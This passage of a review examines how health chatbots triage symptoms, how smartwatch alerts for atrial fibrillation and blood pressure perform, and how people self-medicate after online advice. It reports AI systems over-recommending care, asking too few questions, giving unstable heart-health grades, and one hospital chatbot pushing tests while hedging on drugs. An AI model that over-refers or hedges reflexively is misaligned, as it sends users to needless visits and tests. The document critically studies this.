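Overall accuracy varied by less than six points across formats, but the rate of missed emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. With the patient's wording unchanged, the models missed 50% of emergencies when they answered in free text and 21% when they had to answer with a letter.

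The free-text answers explain much of the difference. Two language models scored each answer by assigning it to one of the four levels. They put every answer that counted as under-triage for an emergency in the 24-to-48-hour category, but in those answers the models being tested had usually told the patient to be seen that day. For the diabetes case without test results, they advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the scorers had to choose between two levels that both fitted poorly.

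Doctors may also disagree with the official answers. A physician on the team, who did not know how the language models had scored the answers, judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. If that view is right, most of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors were defensible advice. One doctor's opinion of a small sample, chosen to include difficult answers, is hardly enough to settle this, especially since three other doctors had agreed on the opposite.

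Fraile Navarro and colleagues establish that 51.6% is far too unstable to quote as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies safely. They tested other models, and used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. In that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies. The models also gave new answers in each format, so the comparison can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

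In 60% of the free-text answers, urgent care was conditional on something the model did not know, such as a blood sugar reading. This is close to safety-netting, and a doctor on the telephone would do the same. But it leaves the patient to take the reading, remember the threshold and act on it. It also gives an anxious person a list of things to check. Someone trying to follow a plan that a physician considers safe could therefore miss urgent care or seek care they don't need.

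Advice that was too urgent or not urgent enough remained common when the models answered patients' own words in free text, without the exam-like rules. The two scorers made 1,440 judgements in total, and rated answers too urgent 170 times and not urgent enough 137 times.

A better instruction might help more. In a small extra test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. Accuracy reached 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 88.3% for GPT-5.4, the highest in the paper. The distinction also matters for worry, because a possible cancer can be serious without requiring a hospital visit that night. Longer reasoning did not seem to help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.7% with extended thinking and 86.7% without it, mainly because extended thinking led it to over-triage more of the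 cases without measurements. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### When the right advice is a question

In all these tests, the tool had to give its advice after one message. In *CARE-BENCH*, which Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) released in August, the best response can be to ask a question first. Someone who types only that they feel dizzy has not said enough to choose a level of care. They need an ambulance if they then mention weakness on one side, but probably just need to eat if they skipped lunch and soon felt better.

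Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from online medical consultations, simulated GP appointments and patients' messages to doctors. They reveal the patient's information in up to three steps. Each step has one right action: ask for missing information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care. They reserved 123 cases, with 269 steps, for the final test of 11 models.

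Every model answered each step twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction. The instruction told it to answer briefly and safely, give the appropriate next action, ask questions only when it needed more information to decide, and state clearly if care was urgent. The models chose the right action in these shares of the answers:

| Right action | Patient's words only | With the short instruction |
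|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The instruction improved three of the four results but made advice on self-care worse. Across the 11 models, correct self-care answers fell from about 295 of 539 to about 244, while the models became much better at recommending an appointment when the patient needed one. They seem to have become more likely to recommend appointments in general, including to people who could have stayed at home.

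The wording of the instructions may have contributed to this. They told the models to make urgent care clear and not to replace a clinician, but did not tell them to say plainly when someone needed no care. A model can easily treat an instruction to be safe as an instruction to refer. Nobody has tested a version that gives equal weight to under-referral and over-referral, so this explanation remains a guess.

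The worst result in the table is for missing information. The models asked for the information they needed in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right action, even though the instruction explicitly allowed questions. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment, which happened in 338 of 814 answers. This advice may be harmless, but it can end the conversation before the patient mentions a skipped lunch, which could make the visit unnecessary, or a weak arm, which could make the delay dangerous.

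For example, when ChatGPT was told in May 2026 only that someone felt dizzy, it first advised sitting down and sipping water. It then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, with stroke and heart problems among the possible causes. Next it gave the common explanations, and only at the end did it ask whether the person had eaten, could walk steadily or had other symptoms. Someone already afraid of a stroke would have read about strokes before reaching the questions whose answers could make one much less likely.

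Models did better once they had all the facts. On the public half of the test cases, average accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% over all steps and 73.9% at the final step. Part of the gain may be because fewer final steps call for a question, but it fits the finding by Breda and colleagues that a chatbot diagnoses more accurately when it draws out more information. Asking good questions and making good decisions may also be separate skills. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) tested them separately in *ELICITED*, using simulated emergency patients, and found that models good at one were not consistently good at the other.

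*CARE-BENCH* has weaknesses that make its exact percentages less reliable. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to turn the source material into cases and to classify the models' answers. Two human reviewers agreed with its classifications 95% and 85% of the time. Many of the answers counted as correct come from doctors who replied online without examining the patient. The cases are also tidier than real conversations, because the simulated patient always supplies the missing information at the next step, whatever the model asked.

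### Needless care against missed care

The models differed greatly in which errors they made. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini Pro were near the two extremes when both had the short instruction:

| Error | GPT-5.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended care that was not warranted | 70 of 123 (56.9%) | 18 of 123 (14.6%) |
| Did not recommend care that was warranted | 8 of 146 (5.5%) | 93 of 146 (63.7%) |
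| Recommended urgent care without need | 36 of 218 (16.5%) | 13 of 218 (6.0%) |
| Did not recommend urgent care when needed | 5 of 51 (9.8%) | 19 of 51 (37.3%) |

In the test, GPT-5.5 was much less likely than Gemini Pro to miss cases that warranted care (85 fewer) but much more likely to make needless recommendations (52 more), which looks like an excellent trade-off.

GPT-5.5's tendency to recommend care more often than Gemini Pro looks less favourable if most users have minor complaints. If only 100 of every 1,000 people who ask need professional care, then at the same error rates GPT-5.5 would give about 380 more needless recommendations and catch about 58 more people who needed care. That is between six and seven extra needless recommendations for each additional person caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm that follows from each kind of error, which audits do not measure.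 It could be worthwhile if the missed illnesses were dangerous and the visits were short, but not if most of the 58 had something that would have cleared up anyway.

Two features of the test exaggerate the contrast. The test counts an answer that only asks a question as missed care when the right action was to recommend an appointment, although a real user could reply and get the recommendation a minute later. The right action was to ask a question at 74 of the 123 steps that did not warrant care, so many of GPT-5.5's needless recommendations were premature and might have proved right in the end.

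Hua and colleagues also limited answers to about 225 words, which may have cut some off before they reached a recommendation. They identified 61 Gemini Pro answers, counting those with and without the instruction, that a higher limit might have corrected. Even if all 61 were among its 93 misses and a higher limit had corrected them all, Gemini Pro would still have missed 32 of the 146 cases that warranted care. That is four times GPT-5.5's rate, so the word limit can't explain the whole difference.

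With the instruction, some models distinguished better than others between people who needed care and people who didn't, so choosing a model involves more than deciding which error to accept. The needless-care and missed-care rates added up to 78% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-5.5, 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 51% for Mistral Large 3. A lower total is better, and a tool that recommended care at random would total 100%, however often it recommended care. Mistral Large 3 missed slightly more care than GPT-5.5 (7.5% compared with 5.5%) but made fewer needless recommendations (43.1% compared with 56.9%).

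A few sentences of instruction could also change a model's advice substantially. Mistral Large 3 missed 47.3% of warranted care without the instruction and 7.5% with it, while its needless recommendations rose from 16.3% to 43.1%. The instruction had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose needless recommendations fell from 61.8% to 35.0% while its missed care rose from 6.2% to 17.8%. Developers can therefore make an assistant more or less cautious without retraining it, but they can't assume that an instruction will affect every model the same way. An audit of one version is also weak evidence about the next, and developers have released newer models since these tests.

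Experienced nurses also over-triage more often than they under-triage. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency department visits in which 32.2% of patients received the wrong priority, but only 3.3% received one that was too low, so about nine in ten errors were over-triage. The proportion was almost identical for GPT-5.5 in *CARE-BENCH*, although the model made more errors in total and the scales are different.

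That resemblance is not a good reason to make a chatbot equally cautious. The nurses' patients had already come to hospital, and an over-cautious nurse moves one of them up the queue. An over-cautious chatbot can cause someone at home to make a visit that would not otherwise have happened. People at home are also less likely to be seriously ill than people in an emergency department, so the same error rates would produce many more needless recommendations to seek care for each serious illness caught.

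## Alerts from wearable devices

A smartwatch can alarm someone who feels well, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a headache has already noticed a symptom. The watch takes readings throughout the day, and its software sends an alert when they match a pattern linked to disease. Most of the research concerns atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. As many as a third of cases may cause no symptoms, so a watch could find illness that its wearer would never have asked a chatbot about, but it could also worry someone who had no concerns before the alert.

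### How often an alert is right

An alert's positive predictive value is the share of alerted people who have the condition. It depends on the device's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who get an alert), its specificity (the share of people without the condition who get no alert) and how common the condition is among wearers.

Suppose 100,000 people wear a watch that checks once for a condition that 0.5% of them have. The watch has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

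| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Does not have it | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,445 alerts (31%) are correct. The watch wrongly alerts one healthy wearer in 100, but healthy wearers outnumber ill ones by 199 to one. A wearer who hears "99%" and concludes that she is almost certainly ill has neglected the base rate, the share of wearers who have the condition. If that share were 5%, 83% of the same watch's alerts would be correct.

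A real watch checks repeatedly, which gives it more chances to be wrong. If the watch in the example checked once a month and its errors were independent, about 11% of healthy wearers would get at least one false alarm within a year. That is about 11,300 people, compared with at most 500 true cases, so no more than about 4% of the people alerted would have the condition. With daily checks, 97% of healthy wearers would get at least one false alarm within a year.

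In practice, false alarms cluster in certain wearers. Someone whose heart often produces harmless extra beats may set off the alert repeatedly, while most wearers never see one. Fewer people therefore get false alarms than if errors were independent, but those who do may get several, and they could easily take the second as confirmation of the first.

Manufacturers can reduce false alarms by requiring several abnormal readings in a row. The Apple Watch sends an AF alert only after four further readings confirm the first irregular one. In the invented example, requiring five independent abnormal readings would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the watch would then miss 41% of true cases instead of 10%.

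### The Apple Heart Study

The Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded, is one of the largest tests of these alerts. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the study enrolled 419,297 people who said they did not have atrial fibrillation. The watches monitored them for a median of 117 days and alerted 2,161 of them (0.52%). Among people aged 65 and over, 3.2% received an alert, according to the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*.

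The researchers posted each alerted person a patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, for up to a week. Only 450 people returned a patch with usable data, and 153 of those patches (34%) showed atrial fibrillation (AF). The watch alerted fewer than 1% of participants, so few would have received a false alert even if every alert had been wrong, but two-thirds of the usable patches showed no AF.

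The 34% probably understates how many alerts were right, because AF often comes and goes and people started wearing the patch an average of 13 days after the alert. Of the 249 people whose patches showed no AF and who gave information later, 76 said they had since been diagnosed with it. If the same proportion applied to everyone whose patch showed no AF, about 54% of the 450 would have had AF, though some of them may have developed it after the alert.

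Perez and colleagues also report a much higher figure for people who got another alert while wearing the patch. In 84% of those cases, the patch showed AF at that moment. This is good evidence that the sensor detects AF when it occurs. But the figure overstates how likely AF is after a first alert, because people who get a second one are more likely to have AF.

Of the 1,376 alerted people who answered a survey 90 days later, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of them would have sought care anyway, or whether anyone's health improved.

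### Patients who went to the Mayo Clinic

In *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse*, Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020) searched the Mayo Clinic's records for the four months after Apple released its atrial fibrillation alert. They found 264 patients who had come in about an abnormal pulse on an Apple Watch. Doctors newly diagnosed 30 of them (11.4%) with a heart rhythm problem that required action.

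This does not mean the alerts were wrong 89% of the time, because the records mention an actual alert for only 41 of the 264 patients. Six of those 41 (15%) received such a diagnosis. Many of the other patients may have opened the heart rate app themselves. Also, 58 of the 264 already had AF, so the watch could have been right about them without leading to a new diagnosis. Even if all 30 diagnoses came from the other 206 patients, the share diagnosed would rise only to 15%.

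About 60% of the patients had a full ECG in the clinic, 39% wore a heart monitor, 24% had a chest X-ray and 23% had an ultrasound of the heart. Two-thirds had symptoms such as palpitations or dizziness, which might have brought them in without a watch. But 53 of the 87 patients without symptoms also had tests, and five of them had a chest CT scan, which exposes patients to radiation.

Whether these tests were unneeded depends on the test as well as the result. An ECG takes a few minutes and does no harm, so a one-in-seven chance of finding a treatable rhythm problem seems ample reason to do one. The same chance is a weaker reason to do a CT scan, which doctors don't use to diagnose AF. For people who got an alert but had no symptoms, the chance looked lower, at one in 15, but a single diagnosis is far too little to estimate it from.

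Some patients should not have been using the alert. Its clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) excludes people under 22 (8.7% of the patients) and people who already have atrial fibrillation (22%). The Apple Watch asks users to confirm their age and medical history before they turn the alert on, but this evidently did not stop everyone who was ineligible.

### Worry among people who already have atrial fibrillation

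Some people who do have atrial fibrillation (AF) monitor it more than is good for them. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), by the psychologist Lindsey Rosman and colleagues, compared 83 AF patients who used a wearable with 89 who did not. Their average age was 73. The wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment. Over nine months, they also had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations (procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm).

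Most users said their device made them feel safe. But one in five reported intense anxiety in response to irregular rhythm alerts, and a similar proportion routinely contacted their doctors about abnormal ECGs, according to the researchers' account in Healio (2024). Most of the extra informal contact was through online patient portals, where clinic staff have to read each message.

Rosman's study does not establish that wearables caused the differences between users and non-users, because the researchers did not assign the devices at random. They matched users with similar non-users, but patients with more troublesome AF, or more fear of it, may be more likely to buy a watch. The additional ablations among users could reflect overtreatment or suitable care for sicker patients. The UNC School of Medicine therefore overstated the findings when it announced that the study was the first to show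 that wearables can amplify anxiety and increase health care use in these patients.

In 2020, Rosman and colleagues described an extreme case, a patient with atrial fibrillation who recorded hundreds of ECGs on a smartwatch. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *An Apple (Watch) a Day* reports that the watch's notifications led to repeated, unnecessary visits to emergency rooms, urgent care and other providers. One case can't show how common this is, but the patient's behaviour closely fits the loop in which checking brings brief relief and then more checking.

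*The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with chest pain and no known medical conditions who was treated in a Swiss emergency department. Better alerts would not have helped him, since he panicked after reading too much into unremarkable ECGs from his watch.

Unclear readings are another likely trigger, because people naturally respond by recording again. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes* reports that, in one group of hospital patients, the Apple Watch could not classify 27.9% of first recordings. When physicians read the traces, only 1.6% remained unclear. A frightened person alone at night usually has no physician to read the trace, but a chatbot will offer an opinion.

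### Illness found early

The best evidence that smartwatches detect real illness is a Dutch randomised trial called EQUAL, published as *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026). It enrolled 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Over six months, doctors diagnosed new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of those who wore a watch and 2.3% of those who received usual care, or about one additional diagnosis for every 14 people given a watch. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 57% of the cases in the watch group caused no symptoms, while every case in the usual-care group caused symptoms.

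The trial also shows how to contain false alarms. The watch labelled at least one ECG as AF in 37 people, but only 20 of them had it. Two cardiac nurses reviewed every recording within 24 hours, consulted a cardiologist about suspicious ones and phoned the patient if the cardiologist confirmed a problem. People who buy the watch themselves don't get this review. Visits to the emergency department were slightly less common in the watch group (5.9% compared with 8.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

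Finding AF early is valuable only if treatment helps. All the patients newly diagnosed in EQUAL started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The trial was too small to show whether this prevented strokes, and earlier screening trials had mixed results. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 might benefit more than the very old, who bleed more easily.

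The benefit of watches may be clearer once a patient is under treatment. Consultant360 describes a randomised trial of patients who had just had their first ablation. Those who recorded ECGs on a smartwatch learned of more recurrences within a year (52.9% compared with 34.9%) and had fewer unplanned hospital admissions. The trial is better evidence about cause than Rosman's comparison, and its results point the other way. A watch that tells a patient whether her palpitations are AF may spare her a hospital visit, at least if she has a cardiologist to send the trace to.

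### High blood pressure and the meaning of no alert

In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that checks for signs of high blood pressure over 30-day periods. According to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025), the company set the threshold to keep false positives low. The feature alerts 41.2% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure and about 8% of people without it, so a person's estimated odds of having the condition are 5.35 times as high after an alert as before it.

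What that means for a wearer depends heavily on age. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026) gives these probabilities for US adults who don't know of any problem:

| Age | Before any result | After an alert | With no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

More than half of wearers under 30 who get an alert don't have high blood pressure, and a third of wearers aged 60 and over who get no alert do have it. Jordana Cohen, who led the analysis, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that several patients had responded to their diagnosis with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" Because people can't feel high blood pressure, this false reassurance may do more harm than the false alarms.

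A false alarm about blood pressure is also easy to correct. After an alert, the wearer is supposed to measure her blood pressure at home for seven days with an ordinary cuff and then talk to her doctor. Most people could do this without much distress, but for someone like Pan, who took more than 30 readings in half an hour, a week of measuring could start a much longer problem.

The absence of an alert also doesn't rule out atrial fibrillation (AF). Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, found that how well watches detected AF in stroke patients depended largely on how long each episode lasted and how long patients wore the device.

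### Chatbots that interpret wearable data

ChatGPT Health, the product in the Mount Sinai audit, also lets users connect wearable data and medical records, as Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tried this in January 2026 with ten years of Apple Watch data, including 6 million heartbeat measurements. His column also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

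Fowler first asked for recommendations and red flags. ChatGPT advised him to see his doctor about a rise in his resting heart rate and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. The grade rose to a D after he connected his medical records. His doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the analysis baseless.

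ChatGPT relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. A proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates run low by an average of 13%. Fowler's resting heart rate readings also jumped whenever he got a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently, but ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his heart.

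When Fowler repeated the question, his grade ranged from an F to a B. ChatGPT sometimes failed to retain his age and sex or left out his recent blood tests. Anthropic's Claude graded him between a C and a B-minus, and it also relied more on the VO2 max estimate than Topol thought was justified. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings and was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release.

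The data came from one man, and his request for a letter grade pushed both chatbots towards a verdict the data could not support. They could have declined, as they did when he asked at what age he might die. A grade is also harder to disprove than an alert. An ECG can show whether an AF alert was right, and a cuff can check a warning about blood pressure, but no single test can confirm a B for heart health. The easiest way for an anxious person to check a grade is to ask again, and Fowler's results suggest the answer would often be different.

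The more measurements a chatbot checks, the more likely it is to flag something in a healthy user. Suppose it reviews 20 independent measures and flags any that fall outside the range of 95% of healthy people. A healthy user would have a 64% chance of at least one flag.

Fowler says he "freaked out" over the F and went for a run. He then sent the report to his doctor, who ordered a blood test for cholesterol and lipoprotein(a), an inherited risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had suggested measuring. The test may well have been worthwhile. If so, a bad analysis led to useful care, but only because he had a doctor who could disregard the grade.

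Companies are also building more interpretation into the devices' own apps. Boxall (2026) used Google's Health Guardian features for several weeks and concluded in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them* that they can sometimes do more harm than good and can be useless in a conversation with a professional. He also objects that companies use such features as a subtle scare tactic to sell upgrades.

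## Data on self-medication and acting on online advice

Many people treat themselves instead of seeing a doctor after an alert or a chatbot's answer. Self-medication was common long before chatbots existed, so its popularity is not evidence that AI causes it. Because it is common, a chatbot's suggestion often reaches someone who is used to choosing remedies alone and may already have one at home.

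### How many people treat themselves

Yeamans, Gil-de-Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-medication among general population in the European Union*, used a survey of about 255,000 people in 26 countries that ran from January 2018 to September 2020. Overall, 34.3% said that in the previous two weeks they had taken medicines, herbal medicines or vitamins that a doctor had not prescribed. National figures ranged from about 15% in Spain to about 70% in Finland. *Self-medication and pain in the European Union* reports a higher figure, 42.7%, among people who had been in pain during the previous four weeks.

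Lack of access to care partly explains self-medication. Of the people who had gone without care because they couldn't afford it, 46.5% self-medicated, compared with 34.5% of those who hadn't. But self-medication was also more common among people with higher education (39.6%) than among those with no formal education (15.2%), and among people who had seen a family doctor in the past year (36.1%) than among those who hadn't (28.9%). People often self-medicate in addition to getting medical care, not in place of it, probably because those who feel ill do more of both.

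These figures don't measure unneeded treatment, because the survey counts a woman who takes a painkiller for a tension headache the same as one who takes a vitamin she already gets enough of.

### Why estimates run from 11% to 94%

Yeamans and colleagues cite worldwide estimates of self-medication ranging from 11.2% to 93.7%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in survey methods. Someone who takes a painkiller once every three months has about a 15% chance of being counted in a survey that asks about the past two weeks, but will be counted in one that asks about the past year if she remembers. Counting vitamins as self-medication also raises the total considerably.

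The wording of the question can matter even more. *Parental practices and perspectives on unused pediatric medications at home*, a study in Burdur, Türkiye, measured self-medication twice in the same group of parents. When asked a general question, 1.3% of parents reported self-medication with antibiotics, but when asked about medicines one by one, 40.3% did. For medicines of all kinds, the figure was lower with the detailed question (58.4%) than with the general one (82.4%). Some parents may not have thought of using leftover antibiotics as self-medication, or may not have known which of their medicines were antibiotics.

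Many studies also recruit students, who are easy to reach but not typical. *The Knowledge‐Attitude Paradox in Analgesic Self‐Medication Among University Students in Ecuador* found a self-medication prevalence of 87.5% and cites figures of 91.7% among Croatian dental students and 38.5% in one Ethiopian group.

*Surveying Self-Medication Practices and Attitudes Toward Antibiotic Use Among Adults*, the largest recent review of antibiotic self-medication, covers 71 studies and 63,251 people. It found that 43% had taken antibiotics without medical supervision, with higher rates in sub-Saharan Africa (55.2%) and among students (62.1%). *Household antimicrobial self-medication*, an older review of low- and middle-income countries, found a rate of 38.8%, though it also counted other drugs, such as antimalarials. *Prevalence and predictors of self-medication with antibiotics in Ethiopia* pooled nine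 studies and found a rate of 46.1%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Laws on antibiotic sales explain some of the differences between countries. *Public Patterns and Determinants of Antibiotic Self-Medication and Antibiotic Knowledge* points out that pharmacies in most developing countries sell antibiotics without a prescription. Elsewhere, people take leftover antibiotics, share them with relatives or reuse an old prescription. A pooled figure such as 43% therefore depends on which countries and people researchers happened to study, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the users of any particular chatbot.

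### When self-care helps and when it harms

Self-care relieves pain sooner than an appointment would, costs less, takes no time off work, and leaves doctors free for people who are seriously ill. In the Ethiopian studies, people who took antibiotics on their own said they did so to save money, to avoid waiting, or because the same drug had worked before. Assistants that sent all of these people to a clinic would add to the needless visits that the triage audits found.

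The risks of self-medication include side effects, drug interactions, addiction and late diagnosis. Yeamans and colleagues cite European research in which nearly one in five patients who went to hospital as an emergency with an adverse drug reaction had self-medicated, mostly with painkillers and other non-prescription drugs or with leftover prescription medicines. More than a third of Europeans self-medicate in any two weeks and very few of them end up in hospital, so the one-in-five figure doesn't show how dangerous a typical dose is.

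Careless use of non-prescription medicines adds to the danger. In a Scottish study, 71% of people thought these medicines carried no risk. In Australia, fewer than 20% of patients said they often followed the directions on dose, frequency and duration. An assistant could help by reminding people of the maximum dose, even if it didn't change which remedy they chose.

Antibiotics for colds are the clearest example of unneeded treatment. They don't work against viruses, so the expected benefit is close to zero, while the patient risks side effects and the bacteria that become resistant put everyone else at risk.

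### What people say they did after asking AI

Information about treatments is one of the main things people want from chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 22% of US adults use them for this. How often people act on the information is less clear.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only 63 had used chatbots for health information, and 48.4% of those said they had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Chatbot users were also less likely to check the information against another source (19.4%). With so few users, the margin of error on the 48.4% is about 12 points, and "followed the advice" could mean anything from drinking more water to stopping a heart drug.

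*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found more compliance. In this randomised trial of 2,302 people in the UK, 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice. These participants had a long conversation about a personal problem, whereas many of Yun and Bickmore's respondents may only have looked up a fact that required no action.

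*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. But an AI can also justify wrong medical advice convincingly. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people without medical training could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers.

Four newer US surveys cover particular actions. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports a December 2025 survey of 8,000 adults, 32% of whom had used a chatbot for health information. SingleCare, a drug discount company, surveyed 1,000 adults in March 2026. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a survey of more than 5,500 adults by Gallup and West Health in late 2025. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they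 seek care* includes a May 2026 survey by the insurance broker eHealth.

| What AI users reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted a health professional | 40% | Rock Health |
| Tried a new health behaviour | 32% | Rock Health |
| Adjusted their medication | 18% | Rock Health |
| Used a non-prescription or natural alternative | 25% | SingleCare |
| Started a medication | 23% | SingleCare |
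| Stopped a medication | 16% | SingleCare |
| Skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of the advice | 14% | Gallup and West Health |
| Did not get care because of the advice | 37% | eHealth |
| Got care because of the advice | 30% | eHealth |

SingleCare's figures are the most striking and probably the least reliable. It reports that 49% of AI users overall changed how they took a medication, but its breakdown by age gives 58% for people aged 18 to 24, 49% for those aged 25 to 34, and 38% or less for every older group. Those figures could average 49% only if more than half of the people were under 35, which can't be true of a sample that matched the US population by age. An average of just under 40% would fit such a sample better. SingleCare also doesn't separate people who started a drug on their own from people who asked AI about it and then got a prescription, though it reports that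 a quarter acted without consulting a professional.

Rock Health's 18% is more believable and still large, since it amounts to nearly 6% of all adults. It has a similar weakness, because some of these people will have adjusted their medication with a doctor's help.

Two patients whose doctors spoke to SingleCare show why it matters whether people seek more care or less. One stopped taking metformin, a diabetes drug she needed, after asking AI about its side effects. She had none but was afraid of what it might do in the long run, and she resumed it after her doctor explained that the benefits were much greater than the risks. The other, possibly also out of worry, asked for a long list of hormone tests she didn't need. Doctors don't routinely use these tests because the results rarely change the treatment.

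### More visits or fewer?

In the eHealth survey, more people said AI had kept them away from care than said it had prompted them to get it. Whether this is good or bad depends on how many of the missed visits were necessary, but no doctor assessed this in any of the surveys. Of the recent users in the Gallup survey, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though patients can't easily know whether a test they never had was unnecessary. In the same group, 22% said AI had helped them find a problem earlier, and 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

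Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million Americans skipped a visit because of AI in one month. This looks too high, because even if all of the roughly 66 million adults who have ever used AI for health information were recent users, 14% of them would be only about nine million.

Rock Health found that people who used AI for health used more of every type of care it asked about, from video calls to emergency rooms, than people who didn't. The two groups had similar self-rated health and numbers of chronic conditions, so greater illness doesn't seem to explain the difference. Using chatbots may have led people to seek more care, but people who pay close attention to their health may just use more of both chatbots and medical care. The AI users were also more likely to track their sleep, diet and stress, which fits the second explanation.

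Research on cyberchondria measures worry directly, but little of it examines self-medication. In the review by Yang and Xu, the only two studies of health care use linked higher cyberchondria scores to more use or overuse, and the review does not list self-medication among its outcomes. So there is almost no evidence on whether the people most worried by online searching are also the ones who buy remedies.

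### Reports of harm from Canada

The Canadian Medical Association surveyed 5,000 people in November 2025. The Laker, a Canadian news site, reports that 31% had taken online medical advice instead of a professional's, and 23% had experienced an adverse reaction or other harm after following online advice. Thirty-seven percent said poor access to care and information had led them to try online advice.

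The survey's most widely noticed finding was that people who followed AI's advice were five times more likely to report harm as a result, according to CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026). The comparison is nearly circular, because people who didn't follow the advice could hardly have been harmed by following it. The survey also relied on respondents to judge what had caused their symptoms.

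In April 2026 the association surveyed 645 doctors, and 97% said they had stepped in to prevent or treat harm after a patient followed false online information, including advice from AI (McGill University's *Expert*, 2026). The survey is good evidence that such harm occurs across the country but poor evidence of how often, because a doctor sees thousands of patients. If only one patient in 1,000 ever needed such help, a doctor who had treated 3,500 people would have a 97% chance of having seen at least one of them.

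### A trial in a Chinese hospital

The strongest evidence that AI advice changes treatment comes from an experiment at a hospital in Sichuan, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). In June and early July 2025, the researchers randomly chose half of the patients who had booked online with participating doctors and offered them a chatbot to use before the visit. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits.

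The chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 58.2% of its replies. Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit but an unnecessary test poses no such risk to the developer. This is plausible, though a cautious doctor who wasn't worried about lawsuits might also want a test before prescribing a drug.

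Treatment changed in the same direction as the advice. Offering a chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending did not change.

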